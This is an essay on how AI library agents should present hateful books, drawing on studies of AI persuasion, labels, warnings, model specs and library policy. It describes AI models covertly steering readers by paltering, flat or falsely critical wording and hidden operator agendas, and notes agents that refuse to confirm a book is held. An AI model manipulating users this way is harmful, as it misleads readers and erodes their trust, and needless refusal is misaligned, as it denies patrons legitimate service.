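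All these participants started out unsure, so the results may not apply to committed believers or firm skeptics. The results also concern beliefs about events more than contempt for people, and someone can stop believing in a plot and still despise the group it supposedly involved. Still, the experiments show that a library agent should not argue for a hateful book's factual claims, even if it makes only true statements.

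### Describing and advocating *The Last Clean Valley*

The publisher's blurb is an example of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Its details about a threatened valley and a lone defender are true of the plot, but together they hide what the book is about. An agent that repeats the blurb may sound neutral while misleading readers.

The table gives three ways an agent might present the book to someone who has asked about it. All three are invented.

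| Approach | Wording |
|---|---|
| Description | A fast thriller in short chapters, set in a mountain farming district that drives out an ethnic minority. The novel portrays the minority as liars and parasites and presents their removal as a happy ending. |
| Advocacy | You wanted something gripping, and you won't put this one down. It's the fearless story of a man who sees what his neighbors refuse to see. The other thrillers here are decent, if you don't mind a slow start. |
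| Disparagement | A thriller set in a valley. Some readers find it slow, and there are better choices here. |

The description covers the novel's pace, plot and attitude. It will put many people off and may attract a few. It isn't advocacy in either case, because it gives all readers the same facts and leaves the choice to them. The word "portrays" attributes the contempt to the novel, whereas "reveals" would imply that the agent considers it justified.

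The second version uses several of the strategies from the book experiment, including praise, a link to the reader's tastes and caveats about rival books. The line that the hero "sees what his neighbors refuse to see" is meant to sell the plot, but it also endorses the book's message by implying that he is right about the minority. A model could write this in an enthusiastic recommendation without any instruction about the book's politics, especially if its only information about the book came from the blurb.

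The third version is also dishonest, but it steers the reader away from the book. It calls a fast novel slow, though the agent's real objection has nothing to do with pace. A reader who followed this advice would avoid the book without learning the most important thing about it.

Asking a model to be neutral may not be enough to get the first version. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models summarizing interviews and product reviews changed the framing of the original in about 15% of cases, though nobody had asked them to persuade. One small model did so in more than a third. Newer models may do better, but no model can describe an attitude that is missing from the text it receives. The person who reviews a book and marks it as hateful could also write two plain sentences about it. The agent could then show those sentences unchanged, as the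 simplest agent in the book experiment did with the catalog's own text.

Some readers will ask the agent to make the case for a book. If a patron asks why anyone likes *The Last Clean Valley*, the agent can fairly describe its pace and suspense and state plainly what it promotes. The graduate student may ask how the novel makes the expulsion feel like justice, and the agent should explain the technique in detail. In both cases, the agent can report what the book or its admirers claim without making those claims itself.

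### Steering readers away

Wording that can move a third of readers toward a book can presumably also move many away from one. An operator might be tempted to have its agent describe marked books flatly, add a discouraging caveat, and describe only the alternatives warmly. The models in the book experiment treated unsponsored titles this way, and hedging and flat descriptions were the best predictors of what people chose.

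Negative wording may influence people more than positive wording. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans real products, such as a camera and a dog leash, with AI summaries of customer reviews that the researchers had made positive or negative. The negative summaries changed people's opinions more. People tended to base their judgment on whichever they saw first, the summary or the reviews, and a later summary did not change it. They also often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

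*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their existing political views for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to reinforce those views had no detectable effect. By contrast, the effects on conspiracy beliefs were roughly equal in both directions, perhaps because those participants started out unsure and had more room to move either way. Nobody has tested how well an agent can talk people out of borrowing a book.

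The case for steering readers away from a hateful book is that they lose little and may avoid harm. A man who ends up with a different thriller for his train journey has lost very little, and he has avoided a book that might have insulted him or, less certainly, made him more prejudiced. If the operator means well and the reader is no worse off, objecting to a few unenthusiastic adjectives in the agent's description can seem fussy.

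But this argument also depends on the operator having identified the right books. A filter will wrongly flag some, including histories of racism. If the agent then made those histories sound dull, few readers would notice and even fewer would complain. A published rule that keeps flagged titles off the home screen would affect the same wrongly flagged books, but outsiders could find and correct those errors more easily than if they were hidden in slightly unenthusiastic descriptions across thousands of conversations.

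Good intentions are also a weak defense of covert discouragement, since censors claim them too. An operator that accepts it for racist novels can hardly object when another operator uses the same method on novels with gay characters.

Disclosure alone would not solve the problem. Most people in the book experiment still chose a sponsored title after the researchers warned them about promotion and labeled the books. A library could announce that its agent discourages certain titles, and the discouragement might still work almost as well as before. The announcement would make the policy honest, but readers would still choose based on distorted descriptions.

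Covert steering can also make readers trust an operator less. In the basic income experiment, people whose assistant had argued covertly were somewhat more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The effects were small, and people did not use the assistant less during the study. A library has more to lose than the makers of a research chatbot, because patrons who learned that it had misdescribed one book would have reason to doubt its descriptions of others.

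So using these means to steer people away from *The Last Clean Valley* would probably do less harm than using them to steer people toward it, but it is not much easier to justify. The difference in harm is a better reason for choosing which books to suggest than for choosing how to describe them. The agent can leave the novel out when a reader asks for any thriller, but if it names the book, it should give the same kind of description it would give any other.

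Mentioning the contempt in a plain description will probably reduce borrowing, so critics could call that steering too. But the description influences readers through a fact about the novel that they can check by reading it and that most of them would want to know. Flat or falsely critical wording works only if readers don't find out how the agent chose it. The agent should describe other books the same way. If it mentions that a thriller glorifies torture or ends with the dog's death, mentioning that another celebrates an expulsion does not single that book out.

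An operator can test for unequal treatment by applying the measure that Salvi and colleagues used to marked books instead of sponsored ones. Simply comparing marked books with unmarked ones could mislead, because the marked books may be worse written or less popular. A better test would give the agent the same book with and without the mark, in otherwise identical requests, and compare the length, praise and caveats in its responses. The responses should differ only in the plain statement of what the book promotes. If the agent praises the writing or the plot less when the book is marked, it is steering users.

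The reader who loved the novel's message is a harder case. Models can lower belief in conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments, so an operator might want the agent to try to change her views whenever she asks for a book. The agent should correct the novel's claims if she asks about them. If she only wants something to read, arguing with her would give her a lesson she didn't ask for. Brief covert arguments would be worse, because they would deceive her and, judging by the evidence on basic income, would hardly change her mind.

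## Labels, context notes and opposing works

An agent that names a hateful book can add something about it without arguing with the reader. These additions do different things, though people tend to call them all labels. The table shows four kinds, using the example of *The Hoax of the Twentieth Century*, Arthur Butz's Holocaust denial book, which librarians found on hoopla.

| Addition | Example | What it gives the reader |
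|---|---|---|
| Descriptive note | Butz argues that Nazi Germany did not try to exterminate the Jews. | The contents of the book |
| Warning | Contains antisemitic material that many people will find offensive. | A predicted reaction, and a hint to stay away |
| Factual correction | The Nazis murdered about six million Jews. | A fact about the world |
| Paired work | The library also has *Denying the Holocaust*, a history of such claims by Deborah Lipstadt. | Somewhere else to look |

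### What librarians' rules on labels allow

The American Library Association has had a policy on labels since 1951. The current version, *Labeling and Rating Systems*, dates from May 29, 2025. It accepts labels that help people find things, such as a colored dot on reference books, the word "mystery" on a spine, or a subject heading. It rejects "prejudicial labels", which rest on a value judgment about a work's content, language, themes or creator, and which libraries use to warn, discourage or block readers. It rejects these labels even when the library means well, because they can still have the same effect.

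In the 2019 update of its *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A*, the American Library Association says a librarian should not put "contains mild violence" in the record of a graphic novel, because such a note assumes that everyone in the community holds the same values. The association also opposed age and content ratings in hoopla's catalog, arguing in *ALA's Office of Intellectual Freedom Statement Regarding Midwest Tape/Hoopla* that there are better ways to respond to people's concerns. But it lets libraries supply reviews and other evaluative material if they choose it without regard to viewpoint, and the 2025 text tells libraries that include ratings to name the source of the ratings.

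These rules clearly exclude the warning in the table, but they are harder to defend when applied to a plain description, because someone who enjoys violent comics can use "contains mild violence" as easily as someone who avoids them. The association has a better point about selective notes, since a library that mentions only violence and sex shows what it thinks patrons should worry about. An agent that describes every book in the same way largely avoids this problem.

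The sentence "this book denies the Holocaust, which happened" combines two of the additions, a description and a correction. The description, "this book denies the Holocaust", could also be conveyed by a subject heading. The correction, "which happened", is meant to influence what the reader believes, and the association objects to labels that try to influence opinions. But its objection concerns opinions about library materials, and the statement that the Holocaust happened is a fact, not a value judgment. The sentence is probably acceptable if the library also corrects other plainly false books, such as one claiming that vaccines cause autism, and does not treat the correction as a reason to hide the book.

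The reviewer's mark that keeps a novel off the home screen fits the policy less well, because it records a judgment about the book's themes. However, the mark does not affect any search results, and the association mainly objects to labels that make works harder to reach.

### *Mein Kampf* and *Gone with the Wind*

Bavaria held the copyright to *Mein Kampf* after the war and used it to block new German editions until the end of 2015. In January 2016, the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published Hitler's text with more than 3,500 notes by historians, printed around it on the same pages. The notes correct false statements, trace where Hitler got his ideas, and record what the Nazis later did with them. Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who leads Munich's Jewish community, opposed the edition because she feared it would spread Hitler's ideas despite the commentary.

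The institute first printed 4,000 copies of its annotated *Mein Kampf* and sold about 85,000 within a year, at 59 euros each. Its director, Andreas Wirsching, then said that the fear of promoting Hitler's ideology had proved unfounded, and that according to booksellers the buyers were mostly teachers and people interested in politics and history, not right-wing radicals. This is a publisher's account of its own customers, and nobody tested what they believed before and after reading. The book is also so notorious that its sales can't be credited to the notes, but they show that heavy commentary need not keep readers away. If a patron asks for *Mein Kampf* and the library has several editions, the agent can list the annotated one first, explain why, and list the others below it.

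The second case is *Gone with the Wind*, the 1939 film that romanticizes the slaveholding South. The streaming service HBO Max took it down in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and it quickly topped Amazon's bestseller list for movies and television. About two weeks after removing the film, HBO Max restored it uncut, with a recorded panel discussion and an introduction of roughly four and a half minutes by Jacqueline Stewart, a film scholar at the University of Chicago. Stewart says that the film leaves out the brutality of slavery and explains why it is still worth watching.

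The rush to buy the film followed its removal, so it is not evidence of the introduction's effect. Library books show a similar pattern. In a study reported by Popverse, the circulation of banned books rose by an average of 12% compared with similar unbanned books. No public data show how many people watched Stewart's introduction or what they thought of it. Its merits as a model for a context note are that viewers know who is speaking and can disagree with her, and that the film itself is intact.

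### Whether warnings deter people

Psychologists have proposed two opposite effects of warnings. People may want something more because someone has told them to avoid it (the forbidden fruit effect), or less because it now seems harmful (the tainted fruit effect). Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested both ideas in 1996. Their participants were 360 American college students, according to an overview in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012). The students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films, in which the warnings appeared in capital letters between asterisks.

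Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* reports that warnings increased interest in violent films, especially when they came from the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesperson on public health. People who resent being told what to do were particularly interested in films with warnings. A label that only gave information, such as "this film contains some violence", attracted fewer people than one that added "viewer discretion is advised".

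*Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) reports a different result for food. Another 360 students chose between full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. One group saw the share of calories from fat, another saw the same figure with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no label. Both labels moved people toward the leaner cheeses, by 0.22 standard deviations for information and 0.24 for the warning. Bushman concluded that plain information works at least as well as a warning when people already know and believe in the risk, and that people dislike unwanted advice. Few people think a novel could make them more prejudiced, so a label on a hateful book probably affects people more like a label on a violent film than one on cream cheese.

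Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the forbidden fruit effect came from pairing little information about a film with a prominent warning. They showed 657 Dutch pupils real DVD and game covers, some with the usual small symbols for violence, sex and bad language. The symbols did not make the covers more attractive. On a ten-point scale, pupils aged 9 to 11 rated the covers lower with the symbols (6.12) than without them (6.45), and those aged 13 to 15 rated them about the same either way. Even the 270 most rebellious and thrill-seeking pupils showed no effect.

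An adult using a library agent differs from these pupils and sees a different screen. The agent may show only a title and two sentences, much as Bushman and Stack did, so a warning could make up half of what the reader knows about the book. That is a reason to write a fuller description and leave out the advice.

Trigger warnings, which alert people that a work may recall a painful experience, have attracted more research. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined all the experiments they could find. There were 12, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*:

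| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | Increased |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | None |
| Avoiding it | 5 | None overall |
| Understanding it | 3 | None |

In some circumstances, warnings made people more likely to look. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* cautions that the review excluded general notices such as film ratings, that most studies measured reactions immediately, and that nearly all the participants lived in rich Western countries.

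Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning went on to view the content, mostly out of curiosity. The study does not show that warnings attract people, because it could not determine how many would have looked without one. Bridgland, who led the study, thinks people want to fill the gap left by a vague warning, which is sometimes just "TW". A specific note leaves readers less to wonder about than a vague warning does.

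Content warnings can also make people enjoy a work less. In *Content warnings reduce aesthetic appreciation of visual art* (2025), 213 people each viewed six artworks, some of them after a content warning. They appreciated the works with warnings less, by 0.22 standard deviations, and felt worse while looking at them, but nobody declined to look at any. Similarly, patrons might still borrow a novel like *Beloved*, to which language models already attach warnings more often than to other books, but enjoy it less because of the warning.

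An operator therefore has little reason to expect a warning to keep people from a hateful book. A plain description may put some readers off, but none of these experiments tested that. They mostly varied the warning, not whether people knew what a work advocated.

### Notes beside AI answers

An operator could put a standing notice above the chat, for example that the agent may suggest offensive titles, instead of describing each book. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this kind of notice on 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. One group saw no banner, another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were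 wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. But people were no more willing to repair the relationship and remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, though the results don't rule out a small effect on that conviction. These findings are consistent with the weak effect of "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, and suggest that a general notice cannot make up for a misleading description underneath it.

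Repetition may weaken such notices further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that people who see the same disclaimer on every answer come to treat it as background text, and that some take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Notes on individual books avoid the first problem if they differ from one another.

Factual corrections have a better record. On the social network X, users can add context to a post with Community Notes, which other users rate for helpfulness. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes written by language models with notes written by people. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the models' notes higher on average. Among centrists, the human notes averaged about 78.5% helpful ratings, and the models' notes scored about 10 percentage points higher. A model can evidently correct a claim in words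 that people of different politics accept, though a helpful rating does not prove that a note is accurate. Posts on X also usually make checkable claims, so the results are encouraging for notes on Butz's book but provide little evidence about notes on novels.

### Pairing a book with its opponent

Pairing a hateful work with an opposing one follows the old principle that the answer to a bad book is a good one. It also burdens the reader very little, because the agent names just one more title and the reader can ignore it.

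The main danger is false balance. If the agent introduces Butz and Lipstadt as two views of the Holocaust, it presents a settled fact as open to debate, which is what deniers want. It should present Lipstadt's book as a history of denial, and it should not add Butz for balance whenever it recommends a history of the Holocaust.

Agents that pair books on contested political questions with opposing works should do so in both directions. If an agent adds a critic's book when a reader requests Abigail Shrier's *Irreversible Damage*, it should also add Shrier's book when a reader requests the critic's. Pairing in only one direction takes a side, and the readers who always receive a second opinion will notice. An operator who cannot pair such books evenly should not pair them, and should let readers ask for other views.

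Nobody seems to have tested whether people who borrow a hateful book also borrow the opposing work shown beside it. In the earlier experiment with product reviews, first impressions lasted, so a companion book opened two weeks after finishing the first may come too late to change the reader's mind. The annotated *Mein Kampf* avoids this delay by printing its rebuttals on the same page as the text.

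### When the agent writes the note

A language model can write thousands of notes in an afternoon, but it may have only a title and a publisher's description to work from. If it wrote a note for every title flagged by the filter in the earlier example, most of the notes would wrongly say that a book promotes hatred. A false note is worse than a missing suggestion because it insults the author and readers tend to believe it. The agent can draft notes for staff to check, but it should show readers only those that a person has approved.

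Uneven treatment is harder to see in a single note. If a second thriller portrayed evangelical Christians as vermin and had a city drive them out, it would be as hateful as *The Last Clean Valley*, and its note should use the same verbs. An operator can test the model by writing a synopsis, swapping the group in it, and comparing the notes the model drafts for the two versions. Counting notes on left-wing and right-wing authors is a weaker test, because the catalog's hateful books may not divide evenly between them.

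Even an accurate note can become a lecture. The graduate student asked for fiction that encourages contempt, so one line on how each novel does this helps him choose, but a paragraph on the evils of racism wastes his time. The woman who loved the novel has already read it and needs no note. For everyone else, the agent should give the note once, when it first names the book.

### A note for *The Last Clean Valley*

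A fair note identifies the kind of book, summarizes what happens, and states what attitude the author takes toward the group, in words that an admirer would accept as accurate. If the book makes false claims about real events, the note corrects the central one briefly and names a source. It also tells readers who wrote it and how to dispute it. It leaves out advice, predictions about how the reader will feel, and remarks on the kind of person who likes such books. Built on the earlier plain description of the invented novel, such a note might read:

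> This fast thriller is about a mountain district whose farmers drive out an ethnic minority. The author portrays the minority as liars and parasites, proves the hero right about them, and makes their removal the happy ending. Library staff wrote this note after reading the whole book, and readers can report mistakes in it. The library also has histories of forced expulsions and novels by people who lived through them.

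The note doesn't use the word "racist" because a reader who distrusts the library could dismiss it as an opinion, whereas anyone can check in the novel that the hero turns out to be right. The word would be accurate, and some people will call leaving it out a euphemism, but the note's second sentence gives readers all they need to conclude that the novel is racist.

The system also doesn't add a rebuttal of the claim that the minority are liars and parasites. Butz's book needs a correction because someone could mistake it for history. But rebutting this claim would treat it as a serious question, and members of the minority might find it insulting to see their library do that unprompted.

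A library that follows the association's strict answer about "contains mild violence" would have to keep this note out of the bibliographic record. Staff could instead sign the note and store it with the library's book reviews, and the agent could quote it from there.

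## Who sets the rule: developers, operators, readers and the law

A library is only one of several parties that control its agent, so it can write a careful note for *The Last Clean Valley* that the agent never shows. The developer trains the model to follow certain rules. The operator adds instructions, often through a vendor that adds its own. Readers may be able to change some settings, and legislators and courts limit what everyone else can do. These parties don't always know about each other's rules. For example, nobody at the affected libraries had chosen the filter that blocked searches about Tulsa in Primo.

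### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version dated October 27, 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other binding rules come next, followed by instructions from whoever builds an application on the model, and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and the model can set them aside when the context suggests it should. OpenAI calls the application's builder the "developer", and in a library the developer is the operator.

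In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a library assistant that it can output any book in full, and a user asks for a whole children's story. The model should decline and offer a summary, because respect for creators' rights is a root rule.

OpenAI also commits itself to intellectual freedom, as it did in an earlier revision announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Models should not avoid topics in a way that, repeated at scale, might shut some viewpoints out of public life. If a request could be innocent or harmful, the model should assume good intentions, and it should not question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. These rules support giving the graduate student his list of novels without asking him to prove that he is a student.

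Another root rule forbids models from generating hateful content about people because of their race, religion or a similar trait. Models may quote or describe such content for critical or educational purposes if they don't endorse it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", along with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes a line from a 1930s leaflet, identifies it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. Quoting the same line without that framing would break the rule.

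This rule covers what the model writes, so it doesn't settle whether the model should point to a hateful book that someone else wrote. An agent could fill a home screen with racist novels and describe each one neutrally without generating a hateful sentence. Another agent might refuse to confirm that a library holds *The Last Clean Valley*, although "yes, we have it" isn't hateful either. The rule does limit advocacy, so an agent that told readers the minority in the novel really are parasites would break it, even at the operator's request. A plain description of the novel's attitude fits the exception for objective accounts.

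A separate root rule forbids praising or aiding extremist agendas that promote violence. It is more relevant to *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel about a white supremacist revolution that has inspired real attacks, than to the invented thriller. Even with that novel, telling a historian that the library holds it is different from recommending it to someone who wants to join a violent extremist movement.

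OpenAI's rules also give operators a lot of freedom to steer the model. The model must not pursue an agenda of its own, for example by concealing relevant facts or emphasizing them selectively, but an operator can give it one. In another of the rules' examples, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues that position to a user who may not know about the instruction. An operator could probably use the same freedom to make marked books sound dull.

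OpenAI defends this latitude partly on the grounds that operators with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. That argument is reasonable for shopping apps but weak for a public library, whose patrons usually can't choose another free catalog and may never learn that a rule exists.

### The October 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec so that its guidance follows from five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to more capable models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A request for "more like this" from someone who loved a racist thriller is such a situation.

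The revision seems to have changed little about who can overrule whom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged and their philosophy and practice similar. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Most rules remain defaults that users and operators can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

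OpenAI now warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be replacing the person's judgment with its own. The model can raise something the user may have overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. So the agent can ask the woman who loved *The Last Clean Valley* what she liked about it, but it shouldn't quietly give her gentler books because it predicts she would thank it later.

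The other change is new guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz summarizes it as telling the model to use what it knows without overgeneralizing. One borrowed novel is weak evidence that a reader likes contemptuous books. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and that it should not infer such a wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

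OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so an operator still has to test its agent rather than assume it will follow the published rules.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. The constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Hateful text is not on that list, but Anthropic's separate usage policy forbids customers from using Claude to incite hatred.

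For most requests, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh possible harms against benefits. The weight of a harm depends on how likely and severe it is, how many people it would affect, whether Claude would cause it directly or through someone else's free choice, and how much Claude's help adds to what people can already get. The benefits include education, creative work and access to information. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the downsides of refusing, and not to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe.

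The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. Suppose a thousand people ask a library's agent whether the library has *The Last Clean Valley*. Some are curious, some are studying it, some admire it, and a few may be looking for material to use against their neighbors. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful to everyone else, and a truthful "yes" gives those few almost nothing, since they could get the same answer from the catalog's search box.

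The exercise gives a different result for the home screen. The thousand people who open the app to renew a loan did not ask about thrillers, so they lose almost nothing if the novel is left out, and some of them belong to the group it attacks. Anthropic's method therefore distinguishes between requested and unrequested suggestions even without a rule about catalogs. But two people can weigh the same factors differently, and so might two versions of Claude, which makes the outcome harder for an operator to predict than that of a written rule.

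Anthropic also uses the term "operator" for a business that deploys Claude. It compares the operator to an employer whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow without being given reasons. Operators can confine Claude to certain tasks, give it a different name and tell it not to discuss particular subjects, but they can't turn it against the people it is serving. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

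### What the American Library Association asks of libraries

Developers write rules for thousands of different applications, so the operator makes most of the decisions about a catalog. American libraries have had guidance on these decisions since June 2026, when the Council of the American Library Association (ALA) adopted ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*. Thirty people with very different opinions of AI worked on it. Chip McAuley, who led the group with Ed Sanchez, said in American Libraries' *How ALA's AI Guidance Came Together* (2026) that the group meant to tell libraries "what to consider", not what to do.

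Its section on intellectual freedom advises libraries to review ranking, recommendation and personalization when they introduce a system, after major vendor changes, and on a regular schedule. Reviewers should look for patterns that make particular topics, authors, viewpoints, languages or communities less visible. A library following this advice would notice if its agent stopped suggesting histories of racism after an update.

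ALA also asks libraries to keep predictable ways to find items in the catalog that do not depend on personalization, such as searching for a known item, browsing by subject and using chronological lists. If a library keeps these, an agent's five suggestions can be selective without hiding the rest of the collection.

Before buying a tool, a library should ask the vendor how the tool ranks, recommends and moderates content, and how the library can control those functions. It should also ask whether AI features are on by default and whether staff can switch them off. Patrons should be able to opt out of AI features where possible, and vendors should offer an equivalent service without AI. If a vendor can't or won't do this, the library should record that and identify alternatives.

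The last point is the weakest part of the guidance, because a library whose vendor refuses an audit can comply by recording the refusal. One library has little power to demand more, as the association acknowledges when it promises to put pressure on vendors itself. Still, if a hundred libraries recorded that the same company would not disclose its blocked topics, the association would have something specific to complain about.

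Under ALA's guidance, a library should adopt a system only if it can document a clear benefit and adequate safeguards. Unusually, ALA considers delaying, refusing or removing a product a legitimate professional choice when the library can't adequately reduce the risks to privacy, intellectual freedom, accuracy or public trust, or can't find out what the system does with patrons' data. ALA also says that AI recommenders and chatbots should not replace readers' advisory, which implies that an agent should work alongside a librarian whom patrons can ask instead.

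One sentence is hard to reconcile with any special treatment of hateful books: libraries should oppose AI tools that suppress or "deprioritize" materials, or recommend removing them, when this undermines intellectual freedom, reduces the range of viewpoints or falls hardest on marginalized voices. A filter that automatically hid every flagged title would violate this rule, because its errors would fall mostly on books about persecution. A mark that keeps *The Last Clean Valley* off the home screen also deprioritizes a book because of its viewpoint.

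That mark probably doesn't undermine intellectual freedom, provided that a person has reviewed the book, the library publishes the rule, and title and subject searches still return the novel. The association's guidance seems aimed at tools that reduce access to a work, and a reader could still find this book in two ways without the agent's help. Someone who takes the profession's neutrality strictly would disagree, because a public institution is treating one idea as less fit to be seen. A library that relies on the more permissive reading should say so openly in its policy, because the guidance doesn't clearly support it.

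### How many libraries have a policy

Few libraries have a written AI policy. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026) reports a survey of 327 public library workers in spring 2026. Nine percent said their library had an AI policy, 53% said it did not, 21% said it was drafting one, and 17% didn't know. These figures are rough because the respondents were individual workers and the results can't be generalized to all public libraries.

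Most of the 29 respondents whose libraries had a policy rated it "not at all useful" for evaluating AI tools. Of the fifteen who identified gaps, twelve chose patrons' use of AI and ten chose the process for evaluating or approving new tools. The second gap matters more for recommenders, because a vendor can add one to an app the library already uses, as OverDrive did with Libby. A policy that only covers when staff may use ChatGPT would not apply to that kind of addition.

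Evjy (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies*, studied documents from 16 library systems and found that most favored "responsible innovation" but differed widely in how much risk they accepted. *Accountability, Integrity* describes a search of American and Canadian library websites for such policies and states that no earlier published analysis was known. Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence* defines AI to include systems that make recommendations. This is a useful start because it brings a book recommender under the policy even if nobody at the library thinks of it as AI.

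### Settings that readers control

An operator can leave some of these choices to readers. Two European laws require certain large services to do so.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services that host users' posts to give adults tools for controlling some kinds of lawful content, including content that abuses people for their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment, or incites hatred against them. Each tool must either make the user less likely to encounter such content or alert the user to what it is. The service must also give adults an early chance to keep or change the tools' default settings.

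Ministers first planned duties covering content that was "legal but harmful" to adults. They dropped that plan in November 2022, after critics said it would push companies to remove lawful speech, and strengthened the user tools instead. The resulting law comes close to treating hateful content as a matter of personal preference. This respects adults' choices but does nothing about what other people see, which was Waldron's concern.

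The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more generally. Online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled one.

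Another provision generally requires a service in the EU to tell users, with reasons, when it demotes something they supplied for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. Under this rule, an author or seller would have learned of a quiet "do not promote" setting like Amazon's and could have objected right away.

Neither law fits most catalogs. Both mainly cover material that users supply, such as posts, videos or a marketplace seller's listings. A library's licensed e-books and a streaming service's films generally fall outside them. But a library could adopt the same ideas voluntarily, with a setting for marked titles that has three positions:

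- **Standard:** the agent leaves marked titles out of unrequested suggestions and general requests.
- **Wider:** marked titles can appear anywhere, with the staff's notes.
- **Narrower:** the agent names a marked title only if the reader asks for it by name.

Readers who choose the wider setting have agreed to receive suggestions that would otherwise be unrequested. The library still doesn't have to praise the books or put them first. An operator could reasonably decline to offer this setting, since readers can still search for any title, but offering it would answer the complaint that the library decides for adults what they may come across.

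A separate switch should turn off recommendations based on borrowing history. Readers who used it would get less personalized suggestions, but they would avoid the effect that viewing history had in the YouTube experiment.

These settings need care, because a record that someone "wants to see hateful books" can be damaging. The app could store the choice on the reader's device and never send it to the vendor. Settings also can't replace a good default, because many people never open a settings menu, and the woman renewing her loan is unlikely to look for one before the five covers appear.

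### Whose speech is a recommendation?

In the United States, the main legal dispute is whether a recommendation is the service's own speech. The answer affects how far the government can regulate recommenders and whether people can sue over recommendations.

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much like a newspaper editor choosing articles. Under the First Amendment, she explained, the state may not change that arrangement merely because it would prefer a different balance of views.

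Kagan did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards of their own. Many book recommenders may work this way, since they look for items similar to what a reader has liked. A bookseller that keeps hateful books off its home screen is applying a content standard, so its rule may have stronger constitutional protection than an algorithm that recommends whatever sells.

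Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but also wrote separately about AI. She asked whether any person has made an expressive choice that the First Amendment protects if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool," simply tell it to remove hateful content, and let a large language model decide what counts as hateful. She contrasted this with an algorithm that carries out a decision people have already made about what to show. Justice Samuel Alito, in an opinion that two other justices joined, raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose decisions even their makers don't understand.

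Neither Barrett nor the Court answered her question, but it suggests another reason to have a person review flagged books. If bookshop staff read *The Last Clean Valley*, mark it and set the software to keep marked titles off the home screen, people have made the decision and the software carries it out. If the shop instead tells a model to hide anything hateful and never checks the results, it is in the position Barrett described.

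Weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, used *Moody* against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video TikTok showed her on her personal feed. Her mother sued, and TikTok relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are not just other people's content, so Section 230 did not bar the mother's claims over them.

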